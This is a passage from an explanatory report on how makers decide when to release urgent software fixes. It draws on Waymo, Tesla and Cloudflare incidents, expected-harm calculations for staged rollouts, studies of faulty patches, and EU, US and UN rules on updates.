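penalty for waiting = 10 × chance that the car is blocking the bus

penalty for driving on = w × chance that the bus is still loading

The weight w represents how much importance the software gives to staying stopped. It starts at 6, and the patch raises it to 12.

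| Situation | Chance of blocking | Chance of loading | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for driving on | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 5.4 | Waits |
| New prediction method | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 | 5.4 | Drives on |
| Patch (w = 12) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7 | 10.8 | Waits |
| Patch, but a truck hides some of the lights | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 | Drives on |
| Patch, but a remote assistant says the signals are off | 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Drives on |

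The new prediction method causes the fault even though both weights stay the same. The patch fixes the case the engineers were looking at, but the car still drives on when its view of the bus is unclear. No weight would help in the last row, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

Engineers could raise w to 30, which would make the car wait when a truck hides some of the lights. But the car would then also wait behind a parked, empty bus when it estimated only a 30% chance that the bus was loading, even with an ambulance stuck behind the car. With w at 12, the car would have moved aside.

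Waymo has not published its actual calculation, and the software may rank its goals in a fixed order instead of weighing them. A fixed order would have a similar problem. Ten goals form 45 pairs, and correcting the order of one pair doesn't show that the other 44 are right. The November 2025 update put staying stopped for a school bus above making way for other vehicles. That change had no obvious bearing on whether a row of cones should matter more than an obstacle in the next lane, the kind of choice that went wrong on freeways the following spring.

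The June update contained another narrow correction, which improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. On 6 November, according to Freedom Bunker, police were holding traffic back so that someone could clear debris from the road. The improvement would not have applied if the car had not detected a possible construction zone, although the right response in both situations is essentially to stay behind the flashing lights.

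To check a change in the car's priorities, engineers could simulate conflicts between each pair of goals and vary what the car can see. They would test the school bus with an ambulance behind it, with low sun on its lights, and with a truck in front of its stop arm. Most of these tests would have nothing to do with the incident that prompted the patch, so engineers in a hurry might skip them.

### Restrictions need testing too

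Waymo can easily keep its cars off freeways because its maps show which roads are freeways. Customers still get a taxi, though a ride on surface streets may take longer and cost more.

Flooding was a harder problem to fix. In spring 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary measure, Waymo set stricter weather limits on when the cars could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April, more than two weeks before Waymo submitted its recall report.

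CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits do not seem to have been enough. A weather restriction works only if the company knows where the water is, and a street can flood within minutes of a downpour. Suspending service in a whole city is cruder but does not require predicting which streets will flood.

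### The slower hand-signal fix

Waymo took much longer to address another fault. On 8 May 2026, one of its cars stopped at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of the recall filing. Passing traffic then hid an officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

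A human driver would remember that an officer had told them to stop. A software fix could make the car remember too, but engineers would have to decide for how long. A passing truck could cause another crash if the car forgot after five seconds, while a car that never forgot might block the intersection after the officer had left.

Waymo began sending an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, the same day it filed the one for closed lanes. The time in the table runs from the first known incident to the last updated car.

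| Fault | Time | Software installed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 56 days | 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, and a federal inquiry into the remedy |
| Freeway construction zones | 79 days | 16–29 June 2026 | More closed-lane entries from October |
| Hand signals | 182 days | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

It was too soon to conclude that the slower fix was better, because it had been in every car for only two weeks when Waymo filed the recall. After two weeks, the school bus update might have looked just as successful to anyone who did not have Austin's records. The seven-week rollout gave hidden faults more time to appear, but it also left some cars without the correction for six months after the crash.

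Recall dates are a poor measure of how quickly a company repairs its cars, because a recall can come before or after the fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 but concerns software that Waymo had begun replacing in November 2024. For the two freeway faults, Waymo decided on a recall before it had installed a fix in its cars.

### Waymo's overall safety record

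Waymo calls the two November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Around the time of the school bus recall, the company claimed that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, BGR reported. By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

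These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the trend has some outside support. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, published in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

The overall safety record is important for deciding whether the cars should be on the road. If they prevent most serious crashes, taking them all out of service over a rare fault could lead to more deaths. But an average over millions of miles can't show whether a particular patch worked. Waymo carries passengers on over half a million trips a week, so 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days amount to about one for every 260,000 trips. That rate could double or fall to zero without visibly changing the company's crash statistics.

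The lack of collisions is also limited evidence of safety. As with a small canary group, 11 entries without a collision can't rule out a risk as high as 24% per entry. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid people and vehicles. But road workers behind a line of cones reasonably expect no traffic there, and luck may explain why none of the 11 entries ended in a collision.

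The fleet is growing too. A June 2024 recall covered 672 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), and the closed-lane recall covers nearly seven times as many. A rare fault shows up sooner in a larger fleet, but it also causes more incidents while engineers work to fix it.

### Cars that households own

Tesla's software fixes are harder to deliver and judge because customers own their cars and share the driving with the software. Two Tesla recalls show that whether a fix works depends heavily on the kind of fault.

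In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Within a day, owners reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla returned cars to the previous version and sent out a corrected version two days after releasing 10.3. Tesla's recall covered nearly 12,000 cars, and the company knew of no crashes.

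Tesla told NHTSA that two computer chips could lose contact with each other after the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks on one chip then ran unevenly and misjudged the speed of nearby vehicles, though the networks themselves had not become worse. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. That is true, and it is a reason to release an update to a few hundred cars first.

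The fix was quick because drivers notice at once when their car brakes for no reason, and because Tesla had a working version to go back to. Neither was true of the December 2023 recall, which covered about two million cars with Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers were not paying enough attention and concluded that the system did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla's update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

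In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency was also concerned that part of the fix was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse.

A few crashes after such an update don't prove that it failed, because no warning will make every driver pay attention. Tesla could have measured the update's effect by sending it to a random half of the cars first and comparing crashes per mile, though the other half would have waited longer for the new warnings. Even then, the drivers who most needed the warnings might have been the first to turn them off.

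## When is it safer to release a fix before testing is complete?

Waymo updated its cars within weeks after the school bus violations but spent six months on hand signals, and it is still unclear which pace was better. A maker has to choose before it knows the results, but it can at least use rough estimates to compare the harm it expects from releasing a fix early with the harm it expects from finishing the tests first.

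Let h_old be the harm that the known fault does each day, and h_new the harm that a bad patch would do each day if every home had it. The patch has a chance q of causing a harmful regression if the maker releases it now, and a smaller chance q′ after T days of testing. If a regression happens, the maker needs D days to stop it. The expected harm is:

release to all now: q · D · h_new

test for T days, then release to all: T · h_old + q′ · D · h_new

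Suppose a thermostat's learned model sometimes classifies an occupied house as empty and turns the heating down. One unit of harm is 1,000 homes going cold for a day. The fault affects 2,000 of the maker's 10 million homes each day, so h_old is 2. A bad patch would affect 100,000 homes a day, so h_new is 100. Engineers think the patch has a 20% chance of being bad, which ten days of testing would reduce to 5%. They would need three days to stop a bad patch.

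release to all now: 0.2 × 3 × 100 = 60

test first: 10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 × 100 = 35

Testing prevents 45 units of expected harm and the delay causes 20, so it is safer to finish testing before releasing the fix. Releasing it early would be safer if testing took more than 22 days, or if the known fault affected more than 4,500 homes a day.

A three-day trial in 1% of homes is much better than either. Its expected harm is about 7, with 5.9 from the old fault continuing in the other 99% of homes for three days and 0.6 from the risk to the trial homes. If the trial reveals a regression, engineers have to redo the patch, and a 20% chance of needing ten more days adds 4 to the expected harm. But engineers would also have to redo a bad patch after a rollback or a failed laboratory test, so this delay hardly affects the comparison.

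The trial's low expected harm depends on it revealing every harmful regression. If it missed half of them, the expected harm would rise to about 37, slightly more than for ten days of testing.

### When the answer changes

The table repeats the calculation for other situations and adds a fourth choice, testing for ten days and then running the trial. It leaves out the cost of redoing the patch.

| Situation | Release to all now | Test, then release to all | Trial, then release to all | Test, then trial, then release to all |
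|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 35 | 7 | 26 |
| Latent fault that only the trial misses | 60 | 35 | 66 | 41 |
| Latent fault that both testing and the trial miss | 60 | 80 | 66 | 86 |
| Bad patch does 100 times as much harm | 6,000 | 1,520 | 66 | 41 |
| Known fault does 25 times as much harm | 60 | 515 | 149 | 649 |

Testing a patch reduces harm only if the tests can reveal the kind of regression the patch might cause. A three-day trial would miss a regression that takes two weeks to appear, as Nest's thermostat fault did in 2016. Laboratory tests might still catch it, for instance by running the device's clock fast. If they can't, releasing immediately does the least harm of the four options, because even ten days of testing would only prolong the old fault.

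The risk of severe harm that the maker can't undo, such as a house fire, is a reason to test a patch before the trial. When a bad patch could do 100 times as much harm, even 1% of homes is a lot to expose to an untested version.

Server administrators have faced a similar choice for decades. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, recommended installing a security patch at the first moment when:

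p_fail(t) ≤ C · p_breach(t)

Here p_fail(t) is the chance that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet, p_breach(t) is the chance that an attacker breaks into the unpatched server, and C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. Over time, p_fail(t) falls as other people install the patch and report problems, while p_breach(t) rises as more attackers learn of the flaw.

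The researchers examined patches from 1999 to 2001 and suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days, because the risk of an undiscovered defect levelled off at around those times. Half of the bad patches went at least 17 days before a public notice of the problem, and one went 500. A three-day trial would probably have missed many of them, although someone may have noticed the problems before the notices appeared.

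Waiting worked for these administrators because others installed the patches first. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the advice to wait would be much less effective if everybody followed it. With automatic updates, every home can receive a patch on the same night, so nobody gets it early unless the maker chooses a canary group.

### Switching the function off while testing

The maker can also limit the harm from the old fault by switching off the faulty function. In the thermostat example, it could turn off the model that detects whether anyone is home and run the heating on a fixed schedule. Some families would then heat empty houses. If that waste is as bad as 500 cold homes a day, switching off the model does 0.5 units of harm a day, compared with 2 from the fault.

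With this restriction in place, ten days of testing followed by a three-day trial would lead to a total loss of about 7 units, the same as the quick trial alone but with much more testing. The advantage is greater when the known fault does 25 times as much harm. If a restriction could stop that harm for the same loss of 0.5 units a day, the total loss would still be about 7 units with the full sequence, compared with 60 if the untested patch were released to everyone.

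Beattie and colleagues didn't consider switching a service off, arguing that anyone who can do without it probably shouldn't be running it. That may be sensible advice for a server, but many household functions are useful all year and still easy to do without for two weeks. When Waymo kept its cars off freeways, for example, its customers could still get a taxi.

The losses from a restriction grow the longer it lasts. At 0.5 units a day, the fixed heating schedule would cause 60 units of loss after 120 days, as much as releasing the untested patch on the first day. Engineers may also feel less pressure to finish the repair once the complaints stop, so the maker should set a review date when it imposes a restriction. Some functions, such as heating in January, are too important to switch off.

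### A flaw that attackers are already using

An ordinary fault usually does about the same harm each day, but a security flaw can become much more harmful once attackers learn to exploit it. This is the best argument for releasing a patch quickly, and attackers have become faster at exploiting flaws.

Mandiant, Google's security business, estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), and one day before it in 2024.

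These averages include only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120. The number of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number published in the same six months.

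The two sources aren't directly comparable. Mandiant measures from the patch's release and gives a mean, which a few very early attacks can pull down, while Garrity measures from the flaw's publication and gives a median. But both show that a maker can't count on a safe period after disclosure. Garrity's figures also suggest that treating every flaw as an emergency would mean rushing patches for dozens of flaws for each one that attackers exploit.

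In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for federal agencies, ordered them to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and put off low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Garrity lists four signs of high risk: evidence of exploitation, attacks that can run automatically, serious technical effects and exposure to the public internet. Agencies must fix a flaw with all four signs within three days, CyberScoop reported. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to the email security company Paubox.

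The last row of the table describes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Releasing the patch to everyone without a trial leads to a loss of 60 units, compared with 149 for even the three-day trial. The maker could instead try the patch on a few homes for an hour. Each hour of the attack adds about 2 units of loss, so this shorter trial is worthwhile if it has at least a 4% chance of revealing a harmful regression. An hour is long enough to reveal that a patch crashes devices on restart.

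An hour may be too long to wait if the attack spreads by itself from device to device. If it has reached 1,000 homes and that number doubles every ten minutes, it will reach 64,000 within the hour. Beattie and colleagues wrote their paper after two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, had spread so fast that some analysts doubted whether administrators could ever patch in time. Even then, blocking the attack on the maker's servers may be faster than updating millions of devices.

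A slow rollout is also riskier for a security patch than for an ordinary update, because attackers can study the patch and attack homes that don't have it yet. After a short trial, the remaining stages should therefore be much quicker.

A patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in. CyberScoop reported that CISA's directive requires agencies to check for intruders when they fix flaws in the most urgent group. A maker of home cameras might similarly have to cancel stolen passwords and check its records for strangers' logins, even if the patch reaches every camera within an hour.

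### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare made two changes to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in the web toolkit React, and the less important one caused the outage. Its firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while checking it for attacks (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect as many React users as possible, engineers began raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, releasing this change gradually.

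During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off by changing a setting, which at that time still went to every server at once.

Staff had used the emergency off switch many times and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but because of a mistake that had been in the code for years, it then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so it returned an error to the visitor.

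The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after receiving automatic alerts. They reversed the setting at 09:11, and traffic recovered within a minute. The failure affected customers who used Cloudflare's older traffic-handling software with its standard firewall rules. The newer software, which had stopped in November, kept working.

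Cloudflare gained nothing by skipping the trial. The urgent change was already going out in stages, and leaving the internal tool broken for another hour would have harmed no customer, so h_old in the formula was zero. A trial of a few minutes on 1% of servers would have revealed the error. People working on an emergency can easily treat every related task as equally urgent, so it helps to ask separately about each change what would happen if it waited until tomorrow.

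After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to release changes to its settings in stages, as well as changes to its programs, but it had not finished this work when the December outage happened. It then halted all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. By May 2026, it had built a system called Snapstone to release changes to settings and data files in stages. Teams can add any kind of setting they consider risky to Snapstone, including a switch like the one that failed in December.

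The company says this work would have prevented both outages. That claim is convincing for the December outage, because the errors began within a minute and were easy to detect. It would be less convincing for a fault that made the firewall slightly worse at recognising attacks.

Staged releases are not always slow. On the Cloudflare service that runs customers' own programs, staff started more than 50 of them in one week. Customers on free plans get changes first, and less critical parts of the service get them faster than the most critical parts. A thermostat maker could similarly start with homes where a failure would do little harm, such as those with a second source of heat, as long as this first group also includes the older boilers and unusual wiring found in other homes.

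### How often are fixes themselves faulty?

The example's 20% chance of a bad patch is close to the rates researchers have found for ordinary software. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes to four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for faults that depend on the timing of several tasks running at once. Programmers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and such a programmer can easily end up writing an emergency fix if the usual expert is asleep.

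Beattie and colleagues found a similar rate. Vendors revised or withdrew 20 of 112 security patches (18%), and three of the revised patches were also faulty. But the researchers sometimes used a broad definition of a bad patch. They treated one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it caused no trouble until it conflicted with another update four months after its release.

Security patches can leave a flaw partly open or create a new one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite an earlier estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. They examined 26 such cases in Linux, the operating system core inside Android phones and many home devices. In 11 cases the first patch missed some of the places where the flaw occurred, and in 15 it was wrong or introduced a new problem.

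Most of these patches were small, but developers usually took 50 to 200 days to discover the mistake. One patch was supposed to clear leftover data from two fields, but because of a spelling error it cleared the first field twice and never the second, which leaked information for over four years. In other cases, programmers fixed the visible crash without understanding its cause, or corrected one part of the system and overlooked a similar part with the same flaw. For example, one patch covered several file systems but missed another that worked the same way.

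A fix can also introduce a new bug that needs its own fix. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes cases in which the fix for one regression caused a second, and the fix for that may have caused a third. A maker that responds to each failure with another rushed patch risks starting such a chain, while a rollback would give its engineers time to think.

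None of these studies compares urgent fixes with unhurried ones, so we can't tell how much haste adds to the risk. They also don't cover learned systems. Almost every retrained model has some negative flips, so q here has to mean the chance that the flips do serious harm, which a maker can estimate only from its own past updates.

Some incorrect fixes simply fail to work, without causing harm. If the true chance of a harmful regression is 5% and ten days of testing reduces it to 1.25%, the expected harm from the thermostat patch is 15 with immediate release and about 24 with testing, so immediate release is now better. The three-day trial still has the lowest expected harm, about 6, if it catches the regression. The choice between releasing now and testing for ten days depends heavily on the chance of a harmful regression, which makers rarely know. The case for a short trial is less sensitive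 to it.

If there is a 12% chance that a patch leaves the fault in place, the expected benefit of releasing it early falls by 12%. More importantly, a patch that doesn't work can do harm because people believe the problem is over, and the maker may lift a restriction that is still needed.

### New filters against misuse of a chatbot

People who discover a new way to misuse a chatbot can share it with thousands of others within hours, so the harm may grow while the maker tests a fix. The maker can update its filters first and then decide whether the model itself needs to change.

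The formula often favours speed here. If a new filter wrongly blocks a question about gardening, the person can ask again after the maker has corrected it. The maker can also detect mistakes quickly by counting how many requests the filter blocks from the first minute. But a filter that blocks a question about a possible poisoning could do serious harm before anyone notices.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 use a new method of misuse. A filter that stops 90 of these and blocks 0.1% of other requests will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or 111 for each misuse it prevents. That might be reasonable if the misuse could help someone kill people, but not if it produces rude poems. A narrower filter might stop only 60 misuses but block just 500 harmless requests. The maker could release the narrower filter first and spend longer testing the broader one.

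Even an urgent filter update needs a staged release, as Cloudflare learned in November from the faulty data file for its bot-detection model. If a new filter fails to load, the chatbot can keep using the previous one. The maker must decide in advance whether the chatbot should keep answering or stop if no working filter remains. Cloudflare has made this choice separately for each way its critical products can fail. A chatbot's refusal to answer might be right on a few dangerous subjects but needlessly disruptive on everything else.

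### What to prepare before the emergency

Cloudflare's engineers had an off switch and a written procedure, but neither helped because nobody had tried the switch on that kind of rule. A maker should test switching off every function it might have to disable, and switching it back on, first in the laboratory and then in a few homes. For the thermostat, engineers would confirm that the heating follows its schedule when the learned model is off, including in homes whose owners never set a schedule. They need to repeat the test after major updates, since new code may depend on the function they expect to disable.

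A maker also needs a set of tests that it can run within an hour or so. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of repeated security patches, recommends checking that the original attack no longer works, that normal functions still do, and that the fix has not introduced new faults. The third check is the hardest to do quickly. For the thermostat, the tests might cover the homes that prompted the patch, similar homes the engineers did not use in training, and the most harmful failures, such as no heating in a frost. They should include a trial rollback. Given the mistakes that Liu and colleagues found, the maker could also look for the same flaw in similar parts of the product, which takes little effort.

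The people who write the patch may be too tired or too committed to it to judge it well, so someone else should decide whether to release it. The maker should name that person in advance, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Other staff should be able to pause a rollout without asking, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a bad patch. The decision-makers can also agree beforehand on rough values for the formula, such as how many cold homes would justify skipping the ten-day test, because agreeing is much harder while customers are complaining.

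These people must be able to reach their tools when the product has failed. Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare gave only a handful of people emergency access, and only to some tools. It has since created backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. It also formed a team to update customers every 30 or 60 minutes during an outage, even if nothing has changed. Such updates would help a household with a cold baby if they also explained how to turn the heating on by hand.

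After an early release, engineers should start running the skipped tests the same day and complete them all. Otherwise an emergency patch that was tested for only an hour becomes a permanent part of the product, and the next update builds on it. The maker should keep the previous version ready and monitor the patched homes for months, since developers took 50 to 200 days to discover most of the incomplete Linux fixes. If a heating patch is released in June, the maker should also monitor it on the first night of frost.

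## What do the law and regulators require of an urgent update?

After a maker decides that an urgent patch is ready, it may still have to report the fault to a regulator, and in some countries it needs permission before releasing the patch. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, which vary by product, place and kind of fault.

| Place and product | Must the maker issue a fix? | How fast? | Approval before release? | Who checks that it worked? |
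|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, connected products (from December 2027) | Yes, for security flaws | Without delay | Not usually | National product authorities |
| EU, high-risk AI (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, if the system breaks the rules | Immediately | New assessment after a substantial modification | National authorities |
| US, cars | Yes, for safety defects | Within a reasonable time, with a report in five working days | No | NHTSA |
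| US, household products | Usually by agreement with CPSC | No fixed time, but a report within 24 hours | CPSC usually agrees the remedy | CPSC |
| US, AI medical devices | Usually voluntary, but the regulator can order a recall | No fixed time, but a report within ten working days | Yes for major changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Food and Drug Administration |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 156, cars | Not under this regulation | No deadline | Only if the update affects an approved feature | The authority that approved the car |
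| China, cars with driver assistance | Yes, for defects | Sales of defective cars must stop immediately | A filing for every update and a permit for some | The market regulator |

### Security flaws in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to phone apps. From 11 December 2027, makers must fix security flaws "without delay" and free of charge. They must do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Home products will normally have to install security updates automatically, although owners can postpone an update or turn automatic updates off. A maker that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

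The Act ties the duty to patch to the risk that the flaw poses, without giving a number of days, and it also requires regular security tests. A three-day trial of a patch for a minor flaw is therefore probably lawful, but the same trial would be hard to justify if attackers were already exploiting the flaw in people's homes. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of July 2026 guidance from the European Commission, adds that repeating the same tests is not enough and that makers must regularly review whether new threats require new ones.

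Where technically feasible, makers must send security updates separately from new features, so that nobody has to accept a new feature to get a fix. This separation can be difficult with a learned system. Suppose a phrase hidden in a song can make a voice assistant unlock the front door. If the maker has to retrain the model to stop this, it can leave out new features, but the retrained model may still fail on ordinary commands that the old one handled correctly (negative flips).

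The Act also lets a maker stop patching an older version if owners can move to the newest one for free and without buying new equipment. A household that prefers its old voice assistant might then have to accept the new one, along with any regressions, to keep receiving security fixes.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most security patches will not need a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements. An update needs one only if it is a substantial modification, such as one that changes the product's purpose in a way the maker had not foreseen or increases the security risk. A patch that only reduces the risk does not count, even if it changes how the product performs. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition,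 an industry group that had raised concerns about this point, welcomed the final guidance for reducing the risk that routine fixes would bring disproportionate paperwork.

### What already applies

Makers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already in people's homes. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and tell them how they can protect themselves.

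These deadlines apply only to the reports, so a maker could meet all of them and still take months to patch the flaw. One break-in may also trigger several reporting deadlines. For example, the EU's data protection law separately requires notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out. The engineers who understand the flaw may have to help with several reports while writing the patch, so a maker should prepare the forms in advance.

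The DJI Romo case shows a gap in the Act's reporting rules, which exclude flaws that somebody discovers in good faith. If Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to thousands of vacuum cleaners after September 2026, DJI would probably not have had to report the flaw as exploited. From December 2027, DJI would have to fix such a flaw without delay in newly sold vacuums and on the server, because the Act also covers remote functions that the maker provides and the device needs.

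Products that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027 will be subject to the repair duty only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A thermostat sold in 2026 could therefore never be subject to the duty. Orrick also notes that software running remotely generally falls outside the Act. A chatbot available only through a website is probably exempt, but the Act may cover a phone app for a chatbot and the servers the app depends on.

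The EU's general product safety rules would normally apply to an ordinary bug that turns off the heating, because it is not a security flaw. They require a maker to immediately correct a product that it considers dangerous and to inform the authorities.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market and another after any substantial modification. Recital 128 of the Act describes a substantial modification as either a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's purpose.

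The same patch could therefore count as a substantial modification under one law but not the other. Suppose a maker retrains a high-risk model to resist an attack, and the new model is less accurate on ordinary inputs. The update would probably still be an ordinary security patch under the Cyber Resilience Act, but under the AI Act the loss of accuracy might affect compliance and require a new assessment.

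Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. It is less clear whether this exception covers a model that engineers retrain at the company and then send to customers, because the recital describes systems that adapt automatically. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

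Makers have time before the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply. An amending law that postponed the rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

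### Paying for a bad update or a missing one

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume either in some difficult cases.

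Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. This defence does not apply if the defect came from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a thermostat fails and a frozen pipe floods the house, the owner may have a claim if an update disabled the thermostat, or if the maker knew about the fault and never sent a fix. But the maker is generally not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner chose not to install it.

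The directive sets no deadline for a fix and requires no approval. It gives makers a financial reason to consider both the harm from waiting and the harm from a bad patch. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so releasing an improvement does not in itself admit fault.

Compensation is a weak incentive when a fault does a little harm to many people. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but a family that spends one cold night at home would probably receive nothing. The maker might therefore pay less compensation for a fault that left 100,000 families cold for a night than for one that burst a single pipe.

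### Cars and household products in the United States

An American car company must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. It does not need NHTSA's approval for a software fix, so Waymo could finish its school bus update before filing the recall.

The law leaves much of the timing to the company, since the five days usually begin when it decides there is a safety defect. NHTSA can dispute that decision, and it can order a better remedy if the first was inadequate. But such a review may come late, as when NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school bus remedy nearly a year after Waymo had updated the last car.

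A company must tell CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a household product poses a serious hazard. Most recalls are voluntary, and the company and the agency agree on the remedy.

A 2026 recall of 220 vehicles shows how this works when the remedy is new firmware. The brakes on Vanderhall's Brawley GTS, an electric off-road vehicle, could engage while it was in the air and then lock the wheels on landing. According to CPSC, the company had received six reports of this but none of injuries. Vanderhall released firmware version 8.1.2 on 18 September 2026. CPSC told owners to stop driving immediately and contact Vanderhall for instructions on getting the update through the company's phone app.

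This recall included a fix and an operating restriction, but both depended on owners hearing about them. Dealers could telephone every owner they had a number for because the recall covered only 220 vehicles, but Nest could not have done that for 440,000 smoke alarms.

The fix would also be fairly easy to check. If the new firmware made no difference, owners would report about six more incidents, on average, over the same amount of driving. The chance of no reports would be about 0.25% if the incidents were independent and owners were as likely to report them as before.

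### Approving a range of updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system for approving changes before a company makes them. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without another application, provided each one passes the agreed tests.

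Suppose a watch uses a learned model to detect an irregular heartbeat. Its plan might let the company retrain the model on new recordings if the new version still detects at least 95% of known cases in every age group and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company discovers that the watch often misses cases in people over 80, it can retrain the model and release it as soon as it passes these tests. The company would need to apply again before making the watch detect a second disease.

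The tests in a plan should also count negative flips, such as patients whose condition the old version recognised but the new one misses. The plan could limit the number of these cases or require a doctor to review them before release.

A plan is less useful in an unexpected emergency, because it may not cover the necessary correction. But a company can often plan its response without knowing what the fault will be. For the watch, the plan could cover returning to the previous model, switching off the heartbeat feature and notifying the wearer, or making the alarm more sensitive within set limits. These measures would protect patients while the company prepares an application for a new model.

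UN Regulation 156, which applies to cars in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, focuses on the carmaker's process. The carmaker must run a software update management system, which an approval authority audits. The carmaker must also check whether each update affects a feature that the authority approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

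Sanghi points out that the regulation does not specify how companies should stage a rollout. A company could therefore have an approved system and still send an update to every car on the same night.

### China's permits for driver assistance

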